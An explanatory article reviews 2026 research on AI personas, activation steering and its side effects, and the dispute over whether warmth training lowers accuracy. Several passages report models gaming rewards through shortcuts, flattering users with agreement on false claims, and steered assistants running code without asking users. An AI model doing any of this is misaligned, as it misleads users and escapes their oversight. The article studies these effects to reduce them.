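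Maiya and colleagues suggest that the misaligned persona's losses came from its training examples. Its list of statements calls for plausible but misleading advice, so many of the examples were subtly wrong answers. The loss was largest on tests that involve recalling facts, as one would expect if the model had learned to give wrong ones. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In its experiments, training on incorrect advice consistently lowered general knowledge scores, while training on malicious characters left them almost unchanged. Wrong content therefore seems to lower these scores much more than a malicious manner does.

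Maiya and colleagues suggest that the changes in the other personas may have been small because character training is harmless by nature, because the adapter limited them, or for some other reason. The robot experiment counts against relying on the adapter, since far smaller adapters did great damage there. The later study *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looked inside models for signs of what they treat as true. Character fine-tuning mostly changed these signs very little. Open Character Training produced an intermediate shift, and in the larger model the character's worldview had begun to affect what the model treated as true. The method may therefore be less harmless in larger models than the tests on small ones suggest.

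### How a habit escaped from the Nerdy personality

Training can also spread a manner to places where nobody asked for it. ChatGPT learned to mention goblins under the Nerdy prompt, then began doing so without it. OpenAI suspected that reusing the model's own answers in training had strengthened the habit. Consistent with this, it found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

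Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit stays with the prompt under which a model learned it. They trained 120 versions of two small models, each to show one of four habits, such as sycophancy or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested every version under the other prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to the others, while habits learned under some more unusual prompts mostly stayed with those prompts.

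They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, so if the training prompt brings out something close to that default, training changes the default and the habit appears under all prompts. To test this, they compared the model's internal signals under each prompt with those under no special prompt, before any training. The greater the difference, the more the habit was later confined to its training prompt (correlation 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other).

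They also intervened directly, first training a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default, then training it under that prompt to be sycophantic. The first step reduced the gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others from 26 points to less than 6. A developer who makes a personality more like the standard assistant may therefore make habits trained into that personality more likely to spread to others.

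The correlations leave room for many exceptions, and an unusual prompt doesn't guarantee that a trained behaviour will stay confined to it. The Nerdy prompt was distinctive, but goblins still appeared in answers given without it, perhaps because OpenAI reused the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues propose a more direct protection, which is to penalise the model during training for changing its answers under a reference persona. They tested this in reinforcement learning where models had learned to get high scores through shortcuts. Without the penalty, models took shortcuts in 42 to 55% of cases. With it, they did so in at most 0.2% of cases under every prompt tested, and they kept the accuracy they had gained from training. This resembles adding held-out tasks to a success constraint, since both extend the training score to behaviour that should stay the same.

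GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found out why its models mentioned goblins so often. OpenAI removed the reward that caused it and filtered goblins out of its training data, but too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to telling the model in the prompt not to mention them.

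## Changing manner inside the network, and what else moves

*Activation steering* alters the signals that pass between a model's layers while the model runs, without changing its prompt or weights. A developer can therefore strengthen the steering, weaken it or switch it off at any moment. But steering one trait often changes others too, which researchers call *entanglement*. Whether steering can change manner alone depends on this entanglement.

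### How steering works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, usually a few thousand of them. To make an assistant warmer, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts that bring out warm answers and on prompts that bring out curt ones, and record the list h at one layer each time.
2. Average the lists in each group and subtract the curt average from the warm one. The difference, v, is the *steering vector*.
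3. While the model runs, add a multiple of v to the list at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the answers warmer and a negative one curter, while α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same subtraction, done separately at every layer.

Some manners are much easier to steer than others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested two models and found that bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both. Rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the ten least effective. Emoji worked very well in one model but not the other. Many traits could not be steered reliably without making the text incoherent, and the most effective ones tended to be styles language models already use a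 lot.

### The arithmetic of a side effect

Suppose that agreeing with the user also has a direction, u, scaled to length 1. The dot product v·u, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far v points along u. Adding αv therefore moves the signals along u by

α(v·u)

As an example in two dimensions, let agreement be u = (0, 1) and warmth be v = (0.8, 0.6). Then v·u = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. With α = 5, the developer adds (4, 3), which includes 3 units of unintended agreement. The assistant becomes warmer, but it may also become more likely to agree with false claims, such as that antibiotics cure flu.

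The developer can subtract the overlap:

v − (v·u)u = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0)

The new vector has no effect along u. It is also weaker. Its dot product with the original v is only 0.64, so α = 5 now moves the signals 3.2 units towards warmth instead of 5. Raising α to about 7.8 makes up the difference but pushes the other number further from its usual value (6.25 instead of 4).

A larger α can't restore any part of the manner that the subtraction removed. For some users, warmth includes agreeing with them about films. If this agreement also lies along u, the subtraction removes it together with the agreement about antibiotics. To remove only the agreement about antibiotics, the developer would need a direction specific to agreeing with false claims, and the network may not have one.

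All of this is exact only at the layer where the developer adds the vector. Later layers transform the signals nonlinearly, so doubling α need not double the effect and can even reverse it. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, used a vector meant to make a model with 35 billion weights use tools, such as web search, more often. Without steering, the model used no tools in 38% of test scenarios. At strength 2 that share rose to 58%, the opposite of the intended effect, and at strength 3 it fell to 26%.

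### Overlap is a poor predictor

If the arithmetic described real models well, a developer could predict side effects by computing v·u for every trait that matters. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They listed 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful intent, and found vectors that reliably steered about 50 of them in each model. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that left the text intact, generated answers at five strengths within it, and had a judge model score every answer on all 67 behaviours.

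Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007. So the side effects come from the particular directions used for steering, not merely from disturbing the network.

Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions (v·u equals u·v), so it can't predict when two traits affect each other differently. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. Low similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests also didn't show that a vector was safe.

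About 64% of the variation in the side effects lay along a single axis from terse to elaborate answers. Steering towards elaborate answers raised initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step support together, and steering towards terse ones lowered all three. A brevity setting that uses a vector for short answers is therefore likely to remove initiative and explanation as well as padding. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

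Ong and colleagues also built a better forecast of side effects. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learned how a change at one layer shows up a few layers later, and how to recognise each behaviour there. Among the side effects their method flagged as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough for deciding what to test first, but not for replacing the test.

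### What else moved

General tests of reasoning can miss most of the damage. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three small models on refusal, hallucination and bias, then measured the effects on the rest of a set of 18 datasets. They took the root mean square of the unintended changes so that rises and falls could not cancel out. By this measure, social behaviour changed by more than 10 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5 in the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2 in all three.

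None of the three steered traits is a manner, so these numbers don't measure how much a vector for warmth would change other behaviours. But the social behaviours that changed most are closely related to manner: flattering agreement, claiming human traits, prolonging a conversation and favouring a brand. Steering a model's manner may well affect traits like the three tested, too. The effects also differed between models in ways that would be hard to predict. Steering against hallucination shifted one model's political answers by as much as 25% to the right and another's by 28% to the left.

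Siu and colleagues found two precautions that help. One is to reject any setting that noticeably changes the model's responses to ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The other is to steer only on prompts that resemble those where the developer wants the change. This usually reduced the side effects without eliminating them, but it worked badly for bias, because the bias prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the steering switched on too often.

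Yap's experiment found traits that steering could not separate. Yap made vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference, and tested each in 50 scenarios where the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector at strength 2 cut this share to 5% and raised the share that ran code from 0% to 48%. All five vectors, including the one for deference, made the model ask less. Yap concludes that they all changed a single tendency to act instead of deferring to the user.

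Overlap between the five vectors can't easily explain this, because they were nearly perpendicular. Scaled to length 1, no pair had a dot product above 0.086, although most pairs came from different layers and are hard to compare. The conclusion is a little too strong for the data. Yap scored the model as autonomous whenever it asked the user nothing, even if it did nothing. The vectors for persistence and risk mainly stopped the questions without adding much action. The evidence of a shared tendency is better for the other three, though the kind of action differed. Eagerness to use tools led to web searches 88% of the time, while autonomy split the calls between searching and running code. Even so, someone who steers an assistant to be more eager may get one that runs code without asking first, and in many jobs asking first is a skill that matters for safety.

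Side effects can also be welcome. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, audited a method that combines steering with training. The developer fine-tunes a model on examples that contain an unwanted trait and adds the trait's vector during that training. Since the vector already supplies the trait, the training should build less of it into the weights. The developer then removes the vector. When Tang and colleagues did this for hallucination, the share of harmful requests that the models helped with on one standard test fell sharply:

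| Model | Fine-tuned without the vector | Fine-tuned with the vector at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Hallucination itself fell much less, with scores still at 70% or more. Much of the apparent gain probably came from the vector restoring refusal that the hallucination examples seem to have weakened.

The sycophancy results were mixed. Llama's share on the same test rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the largest model's share on another test rose from 42% to 59%, while two other safety measures stayed level or improved. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of these runs. Each figure comes from one run without a confidence interval, so the small changes may be due to chance, but the falls of 39 to 85 points almost certainly are not.

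### Steering only the parts that carry style

So far the vector was added to the main list of signals, where everything the model has computed is mixed together. In *Steering at the Source* (2026, first published in March), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues looked for a narrower place to add it. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head adds its own contribution to the list. Izawa and colleagues computed a vector for each head in the same way as before and measured how much it contributed to the layer's overall vector for each of six personas, including humorous, passionate, sycophantic and evil.

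Izawa and colleagues found that the same three attention heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B stood out for every persona, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. They call these *style modulation heads*. When they switched off the heads they had found in Qwen, starting with those three, the personas faded quickly, while the text stayed coherent and general knowledge scores held steady.

Steering only these heads changed style more for the same loss of coherence. Among settings that kept coherence at 80 or above out of 100, Qwen's average humour score was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual method. Steering the heads was best in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. Llama's three exceptions all came from strengthening the harmful traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Strengthening these traits with the usual method also sometimes did less harm to general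 knowledge and instruction following. Style in the narrow sense therefore looks fairly separable, while sycophancy, which changes what the model asserts as well as how it asserts it, looks less so.

The steady knowledge scores are weaker evidence than they seem. In the same study, they usually changed by no more than half a point even when strong steering had reduced the text to nonsense, presumably because choosing A, B, C or D doesn't require writing a coherent paragraph. Two larger models also had such heads, but they were spread over several layers, so the approach may get harder as models grow.

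### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Subtraction can work if the developer finds the right direction to subtract. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, published a method for this in August under the name CAST. They steered three models towards self-awareness, power-seeking and accepting correction, and measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request:

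| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Usual refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The fourth column uses v − (v·u)u from the worked example, where u is the direction researchers usually associate with refusal. This repaired only part of the loss. For the last column, Li and Kasneci instead trained u to find the direction whose removal best restores refusal. The steered trait had to stay nearly as strong, and the model could not start refusing harmless requests. Self-adjusting penalties enforced these two limits, much as λ enforced a minimum success rate in the carrying experiment.

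After cleaning, the wanted trait's average strength was 105% and 113% of the original in two models. In Qwen2.5-14B it was 88%, and about 75% when steering towards the traits. With a strict limit on the subtraction in that model, steering towards power-seeking raised the trait's score by 1.52 points out of 10, compared with 1.64 before cleaning. A looser limit reduced unsafe answers by another 1.3 percentage points, but it also removed part of the wanted trait, so the score rose by only 0.65.

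Users are unlikely to ask a model to seek power, but they would ask it to be concise. Li and Kasneci also applied the method to conciseness to check that it works beyond their main traits. A developer would have to learn a new direction for each vector. An average of the three learned directions undid only about half of the harm when applied to a sycophancy vector.

Cleaning protects only what the training measures. In Llama, steering towards the three traits lowered primary-school maths scores by 5.6 to 6.8 points before cleaning and by 6.2 to 7.2 points after it. Cleaning restored refusal but not arithmetic, because nothing in the training concerned arithmetic.

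### Robots: keeping success by barely changing speed

Steering at a fixed strength failed in the carrying experiment. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute such failures to the fixed strength. Their method, CTRL-STEER, adjusts the strength at every moment. They picked ten internal units in the robot model OpenVLA that are linked to words such as "up" and "forward", and tried two controllers. One is a standard feedback rule that steers more strongly when the arm is far below the target speed, has been below it for a long time, or is falling further behind. The other uses reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for speed and for completing the task.

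These are the results for steering towards higher speed in two sets of simulated tasks. The first set's speeds are averages over its four groups of tasks:

| Steering | Speed, household tasks | Success, household tasks | Speed, pick-and-place | Success, pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| Strong and fixed | 12.3 cm/s | 1.8% | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
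| Feedback rule | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

On the household tasks, the learned controller used the ten units to raise success by almost 5 points, but speed didn't change. The results for height were similar, with success at 73.9% and almost no change in average height. The pick-and-place results are more encouraging, since the arm moved about a quarter faster and also succeeded more often. Part of that increase in success may again come from the reward for completing tasks. A controller trained for success alone would show how much, but Babu and colleagues don't report one.

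### Robots: when fast and slow differ by more than a shift

*DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why simple steering fails in robots. In the part of a robot model that produces movements, a straight boundary could separate the signals for fast and slow motion almost perfectly. But shifting the fast signals across that boundary did not turn them into slow ones. The two groups have different shapes, and adding the same vector to every signal moves a group without changing its shape.

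DiMaS therefore learns a separate displacement for each region of the cloud. It pairs recorded fast signals with slow ones to minimize the total squared distance between partners. When the running robot's signal looks fast, DiMaS finds the nearest recorded fast signal and moves the current signal part of the way to that recorded signal's slow partner. Moving it halfway was the best compromise, since going further slowed the arm more but caused more failures.

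In simulation, DiMaS could raise or lower the speed of both robot models tested, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, while largely preserving success. On long tasks, slowing the arm reduced success from 96% to 90%. DiMaS could also slow the arm on held-out tasks. Speeding it up was harder, and attempts to do so with π0.5 had no clear effect on two task sets when DiMaS had learned from a different one. Vectors and added instructions such as "Do this quickly." were unreliable, and often changed speed in the same direction whether the request was for faster or slower.

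Changing the height of the movements interfered more with the task. When Khayatan and colleagues steered the network to reduce vertical movement in a task that involved putting objects in a basket, the movements became lower as intended. But the hand then stayed too low to lift the objects over the side, which made the task impossible.

### Coupling in the physics

No edit to the network can change the height of the basket's rim, so the basket isn't a case of entanglement, which is a property of the network that a better edit might remove. Babu and colleagues ran into the same kind of limit overhead, when strong steering towards height made the arm hit a mug against the top of a microwave.

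Speed and grasping are also linked in this way. When Khayatan and colleagues steered an early layer of π0.5 to slow the arm, the arm sped up instead, and success on one set of tasks fell to 76%. They attribute the drop partly to the loss of control and partly to the speed itself, since a faster arm has less margin for error when grasping and placing an object.

Suppose the gripper has to close while the hand is within 1 centimetre of the right spot, and the robot chooses a new action every 50 milliseconds. At 10 centimetres per second, the hand crosses this 2-centimetre window in 0.2 seconds, which gives the robot four chances to close the gripper. At 40 centimetres per second, the hand crosses it in 0.05 seconds, and the robot has one chance. A small error in the timing or in the estimate of the object's position that was harmless at the lower speed now causes a miss.

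A developer can find out which kind of coupling caused a failure by having a person or a simple program drive the same arm at the same speed. If the cup arrives, the problem is in the model. If it still falls, the remedy is a better gripper, faster control or a different schedule, such as moving quickly through empty space and slowing down for the grasp.

### Why traits move together

One explanation for entanglement in the network is that traits occur together in human writing. People who write warmly to a friend may also be slower to point out the friend's mistakes, and a model trained to predict their letters would learn both habits as one. If this were the main cause, steering should move traits together roughly as they vary together in ordinary text. Ong and colleagues' results are evidence against the simple version of this explanation, because the pattern that explained 64% of the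 side effects accounted for only 8.6 to 10% of the variation in unsteered answers. But those answers came from models, so the comparison with human writing is indirect. Entanglement can also come from the developer's examples. If the warm examples are longer than the curt ones, v contains length as well as warmth.

Siu and colleagues suggest that shared internal features cause the side effects, but stress that their experiments don't establish this. A network may represent more features than it has numbers in each list, and then their directions can't all be perpendicular. In two dimensions, for instance, at most two directions can be perpendicular. Three evenly spaced directions each have a dot product of −0.5 with the others, so steering along one disturbs the other two. This would explain why side effects look arbitrary and differ between models, as the political shifts did. The CAST result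 also fits this explanation, since removing one direction repaired most of the harm to refusal. However, measured overlap predicts side effects poorly. Features may still interfere in later layers, which comparing the original vectors can't show.

Another possible explanation is that steering changes which character the model is writing as. Guessing what sort of person wrote a text helps to predict the next word, and steering towards one trait could change that guess, which would also bring in the new character's other traits. This would explain how Yap's nearly perpendicular vectors led to the same behaviour, since each would suggest the same bold character. It would also explain the lopsided effects, because a thorough writer usually admits uncertainty, but someone who keeps admitting uncertainty need not be thorough. The opposite political shifts fit this explanation less well, unless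 the two models associate accuracy with different kinds of people.

No experiment above tested these explanations against one another, and more than one may be true. The developer's remedy depends on which ones are. If the extra trait came from the examples, matching the warm and curt examples for length and content should remove it. If features overlap, subtraction can help, provided the developer finds the right direction. If the model infers a character, later layers may rebuild the unwanted trait from whatever the subtraction leaves. The developer would then need to supply a different character, for example by training on examples of people who are warm and still correct their friends. Any of the three explanations could account for the warmth-trained models that made more errors.

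## Finding out whether the style or the training caused a loss

Shared features or a change of character could explain why the Oxford models trained for warmth made more errors, but only if the warmth caused those errors. Further training can damage a model's abilities whatever tone it teaches.

Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 health questions correctly before training for warmth and 72 afterwards. If warmth caused the loss, the developer has to make the assistant less warm or teach it to correct people kindly. If the same training in any tone would have caused the same loss, the developer needs better examples or less training, and the assistant can stay warm.

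A developer can tell these cases apart with a *matched control*, a comparison model trained in the same way on the same material but without the manner under study. If the control also drops to 72, warmth isn't the reason. But there are several ways to leave out the manner, and they can produce different results. A 2026 dispute about warm language models is largely about which of them to use.

### The Oxford experiment

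Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion weights, and GPT-4o. They began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to sound like a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations for ten passes, but tested the version saved after two because the models' warmth rose little after that.

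The researchers tested the original and warm models on medical exam questions, common false beliefs, trivia and conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on false beliefs, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, after adjusting for differences between models and tests. One question was whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which is a myth. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

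Adding personal remarks to the questions changed the gap between the warm and original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), it was 11 points. Warm training worsened *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users regardless of the facts.

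Standard tests of general knowledge, maths and refusals of harmful requests showed little of this. Scores mostly held steady, though the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge and GPT-4o lost about 2. A developer who relied on these tests would have seen little wrong with the other three models.

Answer length doesn't explain the errors either. The warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found an increase of 7.0 points.

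### Why the headline says 10 to 30 points

The study's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.4. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists each model's results under 18 conditions. Each condition pairs one of nine contexts, such as a sad user or high stakes, with the presence or absence of a false belief.

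The increases range from 0.25 points, for the smaller Llama on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen when a sad user states a false belief. Only about a third of the listed increases reach 10 points, and nearly all of those are for Qwen or Mistral-Small. GPT-4o's range from about 2 to 8. The headline therefore describes the worst cases, and the average is a better guide to an ordinary question. The worst cases still matter because an assistant should be especially careful to correct a distressed person's false medical belief.

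The effect of sadness also varied more between models than its average suggests. Sadness widened the gap from 5 to 11 points in the larger Llama, from almost nothing to 13 in the smaller one, and from 10 to 21 in Qwen. In GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the gap was smaller with sad users than on plain questions.

### Training for coldness and prompting for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues made a cold version of the training data to find out whether any training on these conversations would have caused the errors. GPT-4o rewrote the warm answers to be direct and concise, removing the empathy, encouragement and informal language. The researchers then trained the larger Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o on this version. In a separate test without training, they asked for warmth in the system prompt.

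The earlier version of the study gives these changes in accuracy for two of the models, in percentage points and averaged over the four tests:

| Change | Llama 70B, plain question | Llama 70B, sad user with a false belief | Qwen 32B, plain question | Qwen 32B, sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm training | −4.8 | −10.2 | −9.7 | −27.5 |
| Cold training | +7.1 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
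| Warm system prompt | +4.4 | −3.7 | −4.1 | −10.3 |

The cold models were trained on the same conversations and did about as well as the originals or better. The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten answers by hand, so even if all 50 were faithful, GPT-4o could have introduced factual mistakes into as many as 6% of the full set while adding warmth. But the cold answers were made from the warm ones, so most of these mistakes should have remained in both sets. Since the cold models didn't get worse, such mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause of the warm models' loss.

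The cold control covered only three of the five models, however. It left out Mistral-Small, which had the largest loss on plain questions (15 points), and the smaller Llama, whose general knowledge had declined. The researchers had to train the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate because training was unstable, so it had gentler training as well as a different tone.

Cold training can also change accuracy, so a cold model is not a neutral baseline. On plain questions, the warm and cold versions of the larger Llama differed by about 12 points, of which 5 were a loss from warm training and 7 were a gain from cold training. The gain may have come from concise answers being easier to get right, or to finish within the 300-token limit.

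Refusals also complicate the comparison slightly, because the error rates on three of the four tests exclude them. Out of 14,000 attempts at medical questions, the larger Llama refused 633 times before training, 710 times after cold training and only 50 times after warm training. The warm version therefore answered questions that the others refused, and these may have been harder. This could account for at most 4 or 5 percentage points of its error rate on the medical test. It can't explain Qwen's losses, because Qwen refused slightly more medical questions after warm training.

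The system prompt gave weaker and less consistent results than training. It made the larger Llama more accurate on plain questions but less accurate when sad users stated false beliefs. Qwen became less accurate in both cases. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so training damage can't explain Qwen's losses here.

### A control with the original answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, objected in October that the Oxford study lacked a neutral control. They used the same source to build a training set nearly ten times as large, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. One kept ChatGPT's original answers, one used the Oxford instructions for warmth, and one changed the tone according to the subject. They trained three models of about 8 billion weights each on every version and gave them eleven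 tests.

This table compares the first two versions on five of the tests. It gives changes from the untrained model in percentage points:

| Test | Llama, original answers | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original answers | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, original answers | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Common false beliefs | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
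| Honesty under pressure | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical exam questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Training a control model on answers with no added warmth often did as much damage as warm training, or more. Across ten tests of each of three models, excluding a test of empathy, the warm version scored lower than the control in 11 of 30 comparisons, higher in 16 and the same in 3. Shi and colleagues conclude that "warmth is not the root cause". They blame *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the training material and the tests. The training data contained long, varied conversations, while most of the tests consist of a single question with a definite answer.

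The result shows that a drop from the original model's score is not enough to establish that warmth caused the loss. This may be especially relevant to the smaller Llama, the only model in both studies. Without a cold control, Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't tell how much of that model's decline came from training alone.

But the training in the reply was also heavier than in the Oxford study. If each conversation counts as one example, the models received about 500 updates to their weights, compared with about 200 for the Oxford study's open models. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was twice as high. Large losses under these conditions don't mean that the Oxford training caused similar losses.

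The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and false beliefs, whereas the Oxford models wrote their own answers. Multiple-choice scores had hardly changed in most of the Oxford models. The reply also didn't add false beliefs to factual questions, which is where the Oxford study found some of its largest effects. It measured sycophancy with questions about politics, philosophy and research, but the untrained models already agreed with the user at least 93% of the time, so they had little room to get worse.

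### How two controls can disagree

The original answers and the cold answers control for different things. Suppose that the effects on accuracy simply add up. Let t be the effect of training on these conversations, r the effect of having a model rewrite the answers, w the effect of warmth and c the effect of coldness. The changes in accuracy are then:

Original answers: t

Warm answers: t + r + w

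Cold answers: t + r + c

Comparing the warm model with the one trained on original answers gives r + w, and comparing it with the cold model gives w − c, so neither comparison gives w alone.

The control in the reply could therefore hide a loss caused by warmth. Suppose that training lowers the score by 8 points, rewriting raises it by 5 and warmth lowers it by 6. The model trained on original answers loses 8 points and the warm one loses 9, so warmth appears to lower the score by 1 point instead of 6.

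Rewriting old answers could help by tidying them up or making them easier to learn from, and the reply's results hint at this. DeepSeek lost the most from the original answers. On seven of its ten tests other than empathy, both rewritten versions did better than the original answers, even though the two versions had different tones.

The Oxford control could instead make the loss from warmth look larger than it is. If warmth lowers accuracy by 2 points and coldness raises it by 5, the warm and cold models differ by 7. This could have happened with the larger Llama, which gained accuracy from cold training. It is less of a problem for Qwen, whose accuracy hardly changed after cold training.

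A *neutral rewrite* would avoid both problems. The same model would reword every answer without making it warmer or colder. A model trained on these answers would change by t + r, so it would differ from the warm model by w. Neither study included a neutral rewrite.

### Choosing the tone by subject

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the subjects of their tests. GPT-4o wrote new answers to every question in two versions. One was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the subject:

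| Tone | Subjects | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Maths, logic and law | 39.6% |
| Firm | Resisting pressure to agree | 14.6% |
| Professional | Medicine and safety | 29.1% |
| Warm | Emotional support | 16.7% |

Most of the earlier losses shrank or disappeared. Llama lost 1 point in maths with uniform warmth, down from 14 with the large set of original answers. DeepSeek's maths loss fell from 27 points to zero.

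Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the mismatch with the tests caused most of the damage. That may be right, but the smaller set also meant only about 150 updates to the weights, so less training could explain some of the improvement. They could have separated the two explanations by training on 4,803 conversations drawn at random from the large set.

The matched set also included training questions from the same sources as several of the tests, so those tests are not fully held out in the sense used for the robot arm that learned to carry bowls higher. A model that practises school maths in a warm tone may keep its maths scores but lose abilities it didn't practise.

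The results for honesty under pressure are the hardest to reconcile with the reply's conclusion. The test, called MASK, checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, for instance by requesting an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax. Uniform warmth lowered the score in all three models:

| Model | Before training | Uniform warmth | Tone by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
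| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Both versions used the same questions and the same number of examples, so neither the subject matter nor the amount of training can explain why uniform warmth did worse. The test has only 125 questions, though, so Qwen3's 9-point drop is only about 11 answers. Llama's 23-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

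This still doesn't prove that the warm tone was responsible. The matched set had no neutral version, and Llama and DeepSeek also became less honest when the tone varied by subject, so training alone may have caused some of the loss. GPT-4o also wrote the answers from scratch instead of rewording existing ones. When told to be firm, it may have corrected people more often, which would change the content as well as the tone. On the large set, all three warm models scored higher on this test than the models trained on the original answers.

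Choosing the tone by subject had its own drawbacks. It lowered Llama's score for writing code from 0.43 to 0.32, while uniform warmth raised it to 0.50. Uniform warmth also gave the most empathetic answers in 17 of 18 comparisons between the untrained model and the two trained versions. Choosing by subject was also crude, because it assigned one tone to each source of questions. A frightened person asking about a drug dose needs a precise answer and some reassurance, but a rule based on subject would use only the professional tone.

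### Warmth without any training

Shi and colleagues also tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama. These are the results for three of them, in per cent. The warm prompt is the one from the Oxford study, and the last prompt asks for warmth only where it doesn't interfere with accuracy:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, minimal | GPT-4o-mini, warm | GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | Llama, minimal | Llama, warm | Llama, accuracy first |
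|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths | 91.5 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 39.0 | 64.6 | 45.3 |
| Trivia | 73.2 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Common false beliefs | 82.0 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 57.9 | 79.9 |
| Medical exam questions | 75.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 58.6 |
| Honesty under pressure | 12.0 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 50.4 | 38.4 | 84.8 |

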